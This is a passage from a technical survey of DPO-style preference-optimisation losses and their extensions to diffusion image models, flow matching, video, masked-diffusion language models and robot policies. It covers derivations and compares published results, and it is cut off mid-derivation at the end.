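The sigmoid in KTO's loss is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends, so an answer labelled good whose reward is 3 below the baseline has less than a fifth of the influence of one at the baseline. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. This makes KTO less sensitive to mislabelled examples, but it also learns less from difficult ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded methods trained on pairs, for language models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

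Diffusion-KTO applies the same idea to individual denoising steps:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left( w(x_0)\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} - Q_{\text{ref}} \right)\right)\right]$$

Here $w(x_0)$ is 1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the baseline. To train on Pick-a-Pic, the method splits the pairs into a set of good images and a set of bad ones. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that this can introduce a bias. If cats are common among the bad images, the model may learn to avoid cats. A preference pair gives some protection against this because both of its images share the same prompt.

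### Rewards without a reference model

Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), by Meng, Xia and Chen, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c) - \gamma\right)$$

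Averaging over the length $|y|$ stops short answers from scoring higher just because they contain fewer tokens. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines ordinary fine-tuning on the winner with a comparison of odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w)}{1-P_\theta(y_w)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l)}{1-P_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

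$P_\theta(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The first term makes a separate SFT stage unnecessary.

These scores are implicit because they come from the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate scoring network, but they are no longer the reward of the KL-penalised objective. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the reward is $\beta\log\pi(y \mid c)$ plus a constant. Removing the reference model is therefore equivalent to using a uniform one, which makes every sequence of tokens equally probable. This equivalence doesn't hold for SimPO and ORPO, because they divide the log-probability by the sequence length.

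SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions. On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. SimPO's figure is a difference and ORPO's is a win rate, so they don't show which of the two is better.

MaPO (Margin-aware Preference Optimization) is the image counterpart. With $e$ for the policy's denoising error and $s$ for a function that falls as the error rises, its loss has the form

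$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, e_w - \beta\log\sigma\big(s(e_w) - s(e_l)\big)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner, as in ORPO. The second widens the gap between the two errors. Each pair needs two passes through the network instead of four. However, the loss doesn't correct for the lower error that plain images start with because their noise is easy to predict.

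MaPO mostly improves the look of images. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) used several trained versions of SDXL to edit 1,000 images according to written instructions. The MaPO model's edits beat those of the original SDXL 88.4% of the time on LAION Aesthetics, which doesn't take the prompt into account, but only 34.8% of the time on CLIP, which measures the match with the text. The Diffusion-DPO model's edits won 65.7% of the time on LAION Aesthetics and 71.6% on CLIP.

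### Matching scores and reversing the divergence

In diffusion research, the score of a noisy image is the gradient of its log-density with respect to the image, which points towards more probable images. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the score, apart from a known factor. DSPO (Direct Score Preference Optimization), which Zhu, Xiao and Honavar proposed, therefore keeps the form of ordinary denoising training and changes only the target. In outline, the target for a winning image is

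$$\nabla_{x_t^w}\log p(x_t^w \mid c) + \gamma\,\nabla_{x_t^w}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_t^w) - \hat r_\theta(x_t^l)\big).$$

The first term is the target of ordinary fine-tuning, and the second points towards changes that would make people more likely to prefer the image. When the implicit reward is used, the second term is proportional to the difference between the policy's score and the reference model's. That difference is zero when training begins, so DSPO begins as fine-tuning on winners. This may explain why other groups found its results so close to those of SFT.

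DMPO changes the divergence instead. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p^* \,\|\, p_\theta]$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy and $p_\theta$ is the policy being trained. This divergence is large where the trained policy gives low probability to images that the optimal policy favours, so a network with limited capacity spreads its probability to cover them all. DMPO minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_\theta \,\|\, p^*]$, which is large where the trained policy produces images that the optimal policy avoids.

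For a pair with margin $u$ (the scaled difference between the two implicit rewards), the loss is

$$f(u) = P\log\frac{P}{1-\alpha} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{\alpha}, \qquad P = \sigma(u).$$

Here $P$ is the modelled chance that people prefer the winner. The constant $\alpha$ softens the label, so that $\alpha = 0.01$ treats the preferred image as winning 99% of the time. Without it, the loss would be infinite. The minimum lies at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about 4.6 here, so DMPO has a finite target, as IPO does.

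In a two-dimensional toy problem, 60% of the preferred data fell in one cluster and 40% in another. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples over both clusters, while DMPO concentrated on the larger one. Li and colleagues present this as more precise alignment, but the same behaviour could also make a generator rarely produce a style that 40% of people prefer.

Two theoretical claims for DMPO need qualification. Its gradient matches RLHF's only when $\beta$ is 1 and the data contain many samples from the reference model for each prompt. Its training loss is an upper bound only where $f$ is convex. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, $f$ is convex for margins between about −0.4 and 5.6, so this condition fails at any timestep where the margin favors the loser by more than about 0.4.

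On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO's advantage depends on the scorer. After training on Pick-a-Pic, its images had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's for 73.4% of 500 test prompts and a higher one than SFT's for 67.2%. On HPS, it won on only 50.6% of prompts against SFT and 50.8% against Diffusion-KTO. Across 1,500 judgements on 100 prompts, people preferred DMPO's images to those of each other method.

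### Good examples instead of pairs

Diffusion-DRO (Diffusion Denoising Ranking Optimization) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. This reward should score the examples higher than the current policy's outputs. Normally, training alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy. Wu and colleagues write the reward as a log-ratio, as DPO does, so the network that defines the reward is already its optimal policy and the policy does not need a separate training step.

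The loss compares a good image with one that the model generates during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(-\delta,\; \hat r_t^{\,\text{own}} - \hat r_t^{\,\text{good}}\big)$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ is again the reference model's denoising error minus the policy's. The loss has no sigmoid, and training on a comparison stops once the good image's reward exceeds the generated image's by $\delta$. For the generated image, the denoising error is measured against the noise that a recent copy of the policy predicted when it made the image, so only the good images need fresh noise added.

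Each time the method refreshes the copy, the policy and the copy make identical predictions. The generated image then contributes no gradient, so the next update is plain fine-tuning on the good image. The loss starts to push the policy away from the model's own outputs only as the policy diverges from the copy.

The good images were the 500 in Pick-a-Pic with the highest HPSv2 scores, so the preferences came from an explicit reward model, not from human selection. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the images, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same 500 images and used the resulting model as the starting point for other methods.

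| Compared with | PickScore win rate | CLIP win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 87.8% | 48.4% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the 500 images | 71.2% | 66.4% | – |
| Diffusion-DPO, as released | 78.4% | 41.4% | – |
| Diffusion-DPO from the fine-tuned model | 64.0% | 59.0% | 56.7% |
| Diffusion-KTO from the fine-tuned model | 70.2% | 64.0% | 66.7% |

The automatic win rates use Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and the human win rates use prompts released with HPSv2. Training Diffusion-DPO on the same images roughly halves DRO's lead on PickScore. Judging by the CLIP column, training on so few images also seems to weaken the match between image and prompt, for DRO and even more for the fine-tuned models.

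### How much better is the winner?

A preference pair records which image won but not by how much. Diffusion LAIR (Listwise Advantage-weighted Implicit Reward), which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses numerical scores for all the available images of a prompt. An explicit reward model gives image $i$ a score $r_i$, and the method turns the scores of $N$ images into weights that sum to zero:

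$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)} - \frac{1}{N}$$

With $s_i$ for the implicit reward of image $i$ at a random timestep, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LAIR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_i w_i\, s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2\right].$$

The first term raises the implicit reward of images with positive weights and lowers that of the others. The second keeps all the implicit rewards small. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal implicit reward:

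$$s_i^* = \frac{N}{2\lambda}\, w_i$$

Completing the square shows that the loss equals the squared distance from these targets, apart from a constant. LAIR therefore resembles IPO, except that each image has its own target.

Suppose three images have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, with $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. Their targets are then 0.24, 0.01 and −0.26, so the middle image should stay almost where it was. If the data contained only its comparison with the best image, Diffusion-DPO would treat it as a loser and keep pushing its reward down relative to the winner's.

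The target is the same at every timestep, although Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward is naturally much smaller at the noisiest ones. The formula also gives the best rewards for a single list of images, and a network that shares its weights across all prompts can only approximate them.

Wang and colleagues grouped the Pick-a-Pic images by prompt, scored them with PickScore, and tested how much of this information mattered. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 test prompts.

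| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.24 | 0.165 |
| Order of the images only | 21.73 | 0.579 |
| Identity of the best image only | 21.94 | 0.780 |
| Full scores, τ = 0.05 | 21.99 | 0.811 |

Knowing only the best image gives about 92% of the gain in PickScore, so the sizes of the gaps add little. On GenEval, which is independent evidence because it does not use PickScore, the LAIR model reached 51.4% and Diffusion-DPO 43.3%. The Diffusion-DPO figure comes from another group's tests with the same scripts.

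ArenaPO estimates the gap without scoring any images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, use the fact that preference datasets record which generator made each image. They treat each generator's ability as a normal distribution and estimate its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation from all the comparisons. An image's quality is then one draw from its generator's distribution. Given that the winner's quality was higher, the expected gap is

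$$Q = \mu_D + \sigma_D\,\frac{\phi(\mu_D/\sigma_D)}{\Phi(\mu_D/\sigma_D)}, \qquad \mu_D = \mu^w - \mu^l, \quad \sigma_D^2 = (\sigma^w)^2 + (\sigma^l)^2,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a $\sigma_D$ of 1, the expected gap is 1.29 if the winner's generator is better by 1, 0.80 if the two are equal, and 0.53 if the winner's generator is worse by 1. An upset therefore counts as a narrow win.

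The Diffusion-DPO loss then requires the winner's reward to lead by $\gamma Q$, with $\gamma = 0.001$. At a combined scale of 2,500, a gap of 0.80 shifts the margin by 2, so a new pair starts with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5. The estimate is coarse because every win of one generator over another gets the same gap, whether the two images are nearly equal or very different. Li and colleagues report a 79.0% win rate against untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, but plain Diffusion-DPO also beats that model easily, so this figure doesn't show how much the estimated gaps contribute.

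### Linear-DPO

The weight in DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy learns to rank a pair correctly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, argue that this suits language models but makes image models stop improving too early. They start from the gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss, which is the fine-tuning gradient on the winner minus that on the loser, multiplied by the weight $s\,\sigma(-m)$, where $s$ is the combined scale and $m$ the margin. The gradient has the same form for flow matching, with errors in velocity instead of noise.

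Li and colleagues object to the weight for two reasons. First, the scale $s$ appears both inside the margin and in front, so it determines both how quickly the weight fades and how large the gradient is. At a scale of 2,500, they say, training stays stable only with gradient clipping and tiny learning rates, such as $10^{-8}$. They also argue that a language model only needs to separate good answers from bad ones, whereas an image model learns by regression and gains from many small corrections. An image that already wins its comparison may still have a badly drawn hand, but by then the logistic weight is almost zero.

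Linear-DPO removes the outer $s$ and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, limited at both ends:

$$\omega(m) = \text{clip}\big(0.5 - 0.2\,m,\; \eta,\; 1\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Linear-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{sg}(\omega(m))\,(e_w - e_l)\big]$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the policy's denoising errors on the winner and the loser, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the weight as a constant. The floor $\eta$, set to 0.01, keeps every pair slightly active. The reference model also moves. After each step it becomes a weighted average of itself and the policy:

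$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

With a $\gamma$ of 0.995, the reference model moves 0.5% of the way toward the policy at each step. As it gets closer, the margins shrink and the weights rise again. Kang and colleagues instead copied the policy into the reference model at intervals and stopped once the reference model had drifted too far from the original. Linear-DPO doesn't limit this drift, and Li and colleagues choose the best checkpoint for their evaluation.

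The straight line alone does not explain the longer training signal. The table compares the weights at the same margin and leaves out the outer scale.

| Margin | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO | DMPO (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.343 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.149 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.010 | −0.003 |

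Between margins of about 1.8 and 4.6, the linear weight is smaller than the logistic one. Pairs more likely stay active because of the moving reference model, the floor and a much lower scale. Li and colleagues use a scale of 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, at which a reward difference of 0.0006 gives a margin of 0.15, compared with 1.5 at a scale of 2,500. Gradient size may also be a less serious problem than they suggest, because their optimiser, AdamW, divides updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor in the gradient has little effect.

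They did compare the line with three curves from Diffusion-KTO on part of Pick-a-Pic, and the line reached the highest PickScore. But the test used the curves as gradient weights, whereas Diffusion-KTO uses them as the objective itself. The test also rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1 over margins of −5 to 5. The same rescaling halves the slope of the line, which would make its weight last longer than in the published loss.

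In tests, a moving reference model with a $\gamma$ of 0.995 did better than a frozen one, but values of 0.9 and 0.99, which move the reference model faster, did worse.

### When the winner's denoising gets worse

Any loss that depends only on the difference between two rewards can fall while the policy gets worse at denoising both images. In language models, DPO can likewise make the preferred answer less probable. Fu, Wang and colleagues identified the problem in Diffusion-DPO and proposed a safeguard, Diffusion-SDPO, in 2025.

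Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two denoising errors. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the winner's error and raises the loser's. To first order, and leaving out the common weight, the winner's error changes by

$$\Delta e_w \approx -\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big).$$

The two images share a prompt and a network, so their gradients often point in similar directions. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1 and the inner product of the two gradients is 1.5, the winner's error rises, because unlearning the loser raises that error more than learning the winner lowers it. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so this becomes more likely as the model gets worse at denoising the loser.

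Diffusion-SDPO multiplies the loser's gradient by a factor $\kappa$ that keeps the change at or below zero. The calculation above gives the largest factor that does so:

$$\kappa \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle} \quad \text{when } \langle g_w, g_l\rangle > 0$$

In the example, the limit is 0.67. If the inner product is zero or negative, the loser's gradient needs no reduction. The guarantee applies only to the winner in the current training pair, and only for small steps, so other images can still get worse. Fu and colleagues report better automatic scores than with existing preference losses, and the safeguard can be added to other losses that train on pairs. MaPO addresses the same problem by including the winner's ordinary denoising loss.

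### Comparing the results

Most of these methods have been tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on Pick-a-Pic, but absolute scores differ between studies even for the base model. Gains over the base model are easier to compare, so the table gives those, in PickScore points on prompts released with HPSv2.

| Method | Linear-DPO study | DMPO study | LAIR study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (score) | 21.03 | 20.89 | 20.79 |
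| Diffusion-DPO | +0.41 | +0.44 | +0.43 |
| SFT on winners | +0.73 | +0.70 | – |
| Diffusion-KTO | +0.67 | +0.65 | +0.64 |
| DSPO | +0.72 | +0.66 | +0.63 |
| The study's own method | +1.10 | +1.06 | +1.28 |

The gains for the older methods agree well. LAIR's larger gain is not a fair comparison, because PickScore labelled LAIR's training images. The Linear-DPO study also lists DMPO's scores beside its own, but it copied them from the DMPO paper, where the untrained model scores lower. Linear-DPO and DMPO gain almost the same amount over their respective untrained models.

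Fine-tuning on winners did better than Diffusion-DPO here and about as well as Diffusion-KTO and DSPO, probably because many Pick-a-Pic images come from stronger generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them helps. On SDXL, the same fine-tuning lowered PickScore from 22.88 to 22.19 in the Linear-DPO study and raised it by only 0.06 in the DMPO study.

The newer losses' advantage over Diffusion-DPO is also much smaller on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Linear-DPO, DMPO and LAIR lead Diffusion-DPO by 0.69, 0.62 and 0.84 points. On SDXL, they lead by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.08 points.

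## How does the method carry over to flow matching, video and other generators?

DPO can train any generator for which developers can compute, or at least estimate, the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. They can compute this ratio exactly for image generators that produce tokens, but can only bound it for language models that fill in masked text. Flow-matching models are harder still, because their sampling steps are deterministic and so have no usable probabilities.

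### Image models that write tokens

Some image generators work like language models. An encoder turns an image into a sequence of discrete tokens, and a transformer learns to predict these tokens one after another from the prompt. A decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. As with text, the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO loss needs no change. The probability ratio between the trained and reference models applies to the token sequence rather than strictly to the image, because two different sequences can decode to almost the same image.

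Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to Janus-Pro, a model of this kind, in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*. The model generated four images for each of 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark with long descriptions of several objects. An explicit scorer picked the best and worst images as the preference pair. The researchers compared DPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that keeps generating new images and rewards each one relative to the others for its prompt. They also tested both methods on GenEval, whose short prompts were not used in training.

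| Scorer used in training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

DPO did better on familiar prompts (T2I-CompBench) and GRPO on unfamiliar ones (GenEval). With ImageReward as the scorer, DPO lowered the GenEval score for counting objects from 54.4 to 43.4, while GRPO raised it to 62.5. DPO's lead on T2I-CompBench is surprising, since online training usually won in the text experiments. It may partly reflect GRPO's small groups of four images, chosen to keep the computation comparable. Larger groups improved GRPO's results on familiar prompts. Repeating DPO in several rounds also raised its T2I-CompBench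 scores, but eventually lowered its GenEval scores.

Training can be unstable even when the probabilities are exact. *VCE* (2025), a paper on keeping unsafe content out of such generators, reports that applying DPO directly can make fine-tuning unstable.

### Language models that fill in masked text

Masked diffusion models bring the image problem back to text. Training hides a random share $t$ of an answer's tokens, and the network predicts them from the rest. To write, the model starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in over several steps. It can reach the same answer by many routes, so developers replace the exact log-probability with a lower bound:

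$$B_\pi(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, y_t}\big[\ell_\pi(y_t, t, y \mid c)\big] \le \log \pi(y \mid c)$$

Here $y_t$ is the partly masked answer, and $\ell_\pi$ is the model's log-probability for the hidden tokens, divided by $t$ to make up for the tokens left visible.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put this bound into the DPO loss to train LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The margin between winner and loser then contains four bounds:

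$$s = \beta\big[B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

Diffusion-DPO applies the logistic loss to the margin at a single random timestep. Zhu and colleagues make the margin less noisy by averaging over eight random maskings of each answer before applying the loss. The remaining noise still biases the average loss upwards, as it does in Diffusion-DPO. Zhu and colleagues prove that this bias cannot exceed the average standard deviation of the estimated margin. As in Diffusion-DPO, the bias also cannot exceed an eighth of the variance, which is the tighter limit whenever the variance is below 64.

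They reduce the variance in three ways:

- **More maskings:** each bound averages over more random draws.
- **Different masking levels:** each draw uses a new value of $t$, instead of several maskings at the same level.
- **Shared maskings:** the policy and the reference model receive the same masked text, so a token that is hard to guess affects both bounds alike and largely cancels.

Zhu and colleagues call the last of these antithetic sampling, though statisticians usually call it common random numbers. Diffusion-DPO already does this, because both of its models predict the same noise in the same noisy image. The table gives the variance of the margin and the scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and Arena-Hard (difficult chat requests).

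| Masking levels × maskings per level | Shared between models | Variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

More draws improved all three scores. Using separate maskings raised the variance a thousandfold, but it lowered the GSM8K score by less than a point and raised the Arena-Hard score. To explain this, Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate maskings show the model more varied data. Another possible reason is that the logistic weight stays between 0 and 1. With so much noise, the weight is close to 0 or 1 almost at random, but each update still favours the winner over the loser.

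The finished model, LLaDA 1.5, scored 83.3 on GSM8K, up from 78.6 before preference training, and 14.3 on Arena-Hard, up from 10.0. On a harder mathematics benchmark it gained only 0.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from the training data rather than the loss, because the 350,000 pairs include answers from stronger language models and the benchmark comparison has no version fine-tuned on the winning answers alone. Eight maskings take about eight times the computation of one, though Zhu and colleagues put the total at under 0.5% of pre-training.

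### Adding chance to flow matching

A rectified-flow model learns the velocity along a straight path between an image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ back to $t = 0$. Each point leads to exactly one next point. If the policy and the reference model predict even slightly different velocities, each assigns zero probability to the other's next step, and the log-ratio is infinite or undefined.

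Li and colleagues, in the work that introduced Linear-DPO, solve this by adding noise to the sampler and correcting for it:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_t - \frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\Big]dt + g(t)\, d\bar w_t$$

The last term is random noise of strength $g(t)$, and $\nabla \log p_t$ is the score. Time runs backwards here, so $dt$ is negative and the score term pushes the image towards more probable ones, which exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. Individual paths become random, but at every $t$ the images have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. Li and colleagues prove this by showing that the density evolves identically under both samplers.

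The network doesn't predict the score, but the velocity determines it. Adding $(1-t)v$ to $x_t$ gives back the noise $\epsilon$, and the score is the expected noise divided by $-t$:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v_t}{t}$$

After this substitution, a short step of length $h$ draws the next image from a Gaussian:

$$x_{t-h} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(x_t - h\Big[v_t + \frac{g^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_t\big)\Big],\; g^2 h\, I\Big)$$

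The policy and the reference model now have Gaussians of equal width whose centres differ only through their predicted velocities. The rest of the Diffusion-DPO derivation therefore applies, and velocity errors take the place of noise errors:

$$\hat r_t(c, x_0) = \|v - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|v - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\lambda(t)\big[\hat r_t(c, x_0^w) - \hat r_t(c, x_0^l)\big]\Big), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{1}{2g^2}\Big(1 + \frac{g^2(1-t)}{2t}\Big)^2$$

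This form of $\lambda$ assumes $1/h$ steps in total. Li and colleagues instead absorb the step length into $g$ and keep the number of steps as a separate factor. As in Diffusion-DPO, the method uses fresh noise in place of the noise that each image was generated from, which introduces an error. PNAPO reduces this error by storing the original noise.

The derivation leaves the noise strength $g$ open because every choice gives the same distribution of images, but the choice affects the reward through $\lambda$. Halfway along the path, $\lambda$ is 1 if $g^2$ is 2 and about 25.5 if $g^2$ is 0.02. As $g$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ grows without limit, because a deterministic sampler lacks the step probabilities used to compute the reward. A flow-matching model therefore has no single natural weighting over time, and Li and colleagues use a constant weighting.

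They also state that earlier preference methods had overlooked flow matching, but this is wrong. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, already describes Diffusion-DPO training for models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. It reports more attractive images and better spelling, and supports this with a small human study on 128 prompts. In January 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, published a velocity loss of the same form, called Flow-DPO. They obtained it by converting the errors in Diffusion-DPO directly:

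$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2 = (1-t)^2\,\|v - v_\theta\|^2$$

Li and colleagues tested Linear-DPO on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They used pairs from HPDv3, the dataset behind the HPSv3 scorer, because Pick-a-Pic's images are too low in quality for a modern generator. Linear-DPO achieved competitive win rates against the original model, SFT and Diffusion-DPO. However, the judge was HPSv3, which was trained on the same data as the policies.

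### Video

Flow-DPO compares two videos for the same prompt. It adds noise to each whole video and checks whether the policy predicts the velocity better than the reference model does. To collect preference data, Liu and colleagues used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs on visual quality, motion and how well the videos matched the prompt. The researchers trained an explicit reward model, VideoReward, on these judgements and used its scores to label the pairs for Flow-DPO.

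Converting the errors turns a constant $\beta$ into $\beta(1-t)^2$, which is a hundredth of $\beta$ at $t = 0.9$. Liu and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant $\beta$. The table gives win rates against the original model, judged by VideoReward, and the total score on VBench, a separate video benchmark.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match with prompt | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
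| None (original model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.19 |
| SFT on winners | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.31 |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta(1-t)^2$ | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant $\beta$ | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

With the derived schedule, the videos scored well on looks and motion but often stopped matching their prompts, and Liu and colleagues also saw visual artefacts. They describe this as reward hacking and attribute it to the weak penalty at high noise levels. That explanation is incomplete, because the small factor that weakens the penalty also shrinks the gradient there, at least early in training. Liu and colleagues also suggest that an uneven $\beta$ makes a network train unevenly when it shares its weights across all noise levels. The result agrees with earlier findings on images, where Ho and colleagues got better results without the derived weights and Kang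 and colleagues got better results by strengthening the reward at noisy timesteps.

VideoReward both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the high win rates partly show that the policy learned to produce videos that VideoReward scores highly. On VBench, the gain over the original model was only 0.22 points, but human evaluators did prefer the Flow-DPO model. Long training damaged video quality, and training only small LoRA additions to the network limited the damage.

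The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes training a video model on human choices between its own outputs. It reports better visual quality, but proposes adding a reward model and regularly retraining it on new human judgements as the policy changes. A fixed dataset therefore limits this kind of training for video models as it does for language models.

### Robot policies

Some robots choose their movements with a diffusion policy. Given the current situation $s$, the policy starts from random numbers and denoises them in $K$ steps into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries these out, and the policy generates the next sequence from the new situation. A single task therefore involves many complete denoising chains.

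Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, treat each chain as one action. They save its intermediate steps and add up their log-ratios:

$$\hat r_\theta(s, a) = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, s)}$$

Here $a^K$ is the starting noise and $a^0$ is the finished sequence of movements. The policy sampled every step from a Gaussian, so the sum is exact. FKPD, an earlier preference method for diffusion policies, uses a likelihood bound instead. RoDiF applies the loss to the whole chain, so it doesn't need D3PO's assumption that every denoising step of the preferred output was better.

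A similar assumption applies to whole robot tasks. Judging every movement would take too much human effort, so people compare two complete attempts. The loss treats each action in the preferred attempt as better than the corresponding action in the other. If the robot drops a cup in the preferred attempt, then picks it up and finishes the task, the loss favors the drop as well.

The two attempts also soon reach different situations, so the constant $\beta \log Z(s)$ no longer cancels. The log-ratio can still be interpreted as an advantage, which measures how good an action was compared with what the situation allowed. Vatsa and colleagues assume that people judge actions by their advantage. One reason is that a reward for reaching the goal is the same for two failed attempts, even if one came much closer. But their derivation removes the constant only for two actions in the same situation,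 and they apply the result to whole attempts.

RoDiF is also meant to make DPO less sensitive to wrong labels. Vatsa and colleagues interpret each comparison as ruling out the policies that would rank the pair the other way, so a single wrong label can rule out the right policy. RoDiF uses a more conservative rule for excluding policies, which reduces the influence of comparisons that conflict with the rest. Vatsa and colleagues report that RoDiF outperformed existing methods on long manipulation tasks and still performed well when 30% of the labels were wrong.

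## What is an implicit reward used for outside its own training loss?

A policy and its reference model together can score any output. Besides computing the DPO loss, researchers use that score to rate single tokens or reasoning steps, rank a model's own answers for another round of training, select preference pairs, and steer an image generator while it samples. The scores for tokens and steps have the weakest justification, because DPO training constrains only the total score for a whole answer.

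### Splitting the reward into tokens

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

$$\hat r_\theta(c, y) = \sum_{i} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})}$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what each term means. Let $V(s)$ be the value of an unfinished text $s$, which is the reward that the optimal policy can still expect from it, minus the KL penalty. If the next token is $a$ and the text then becomes $s'$, the optimal policy satisfies

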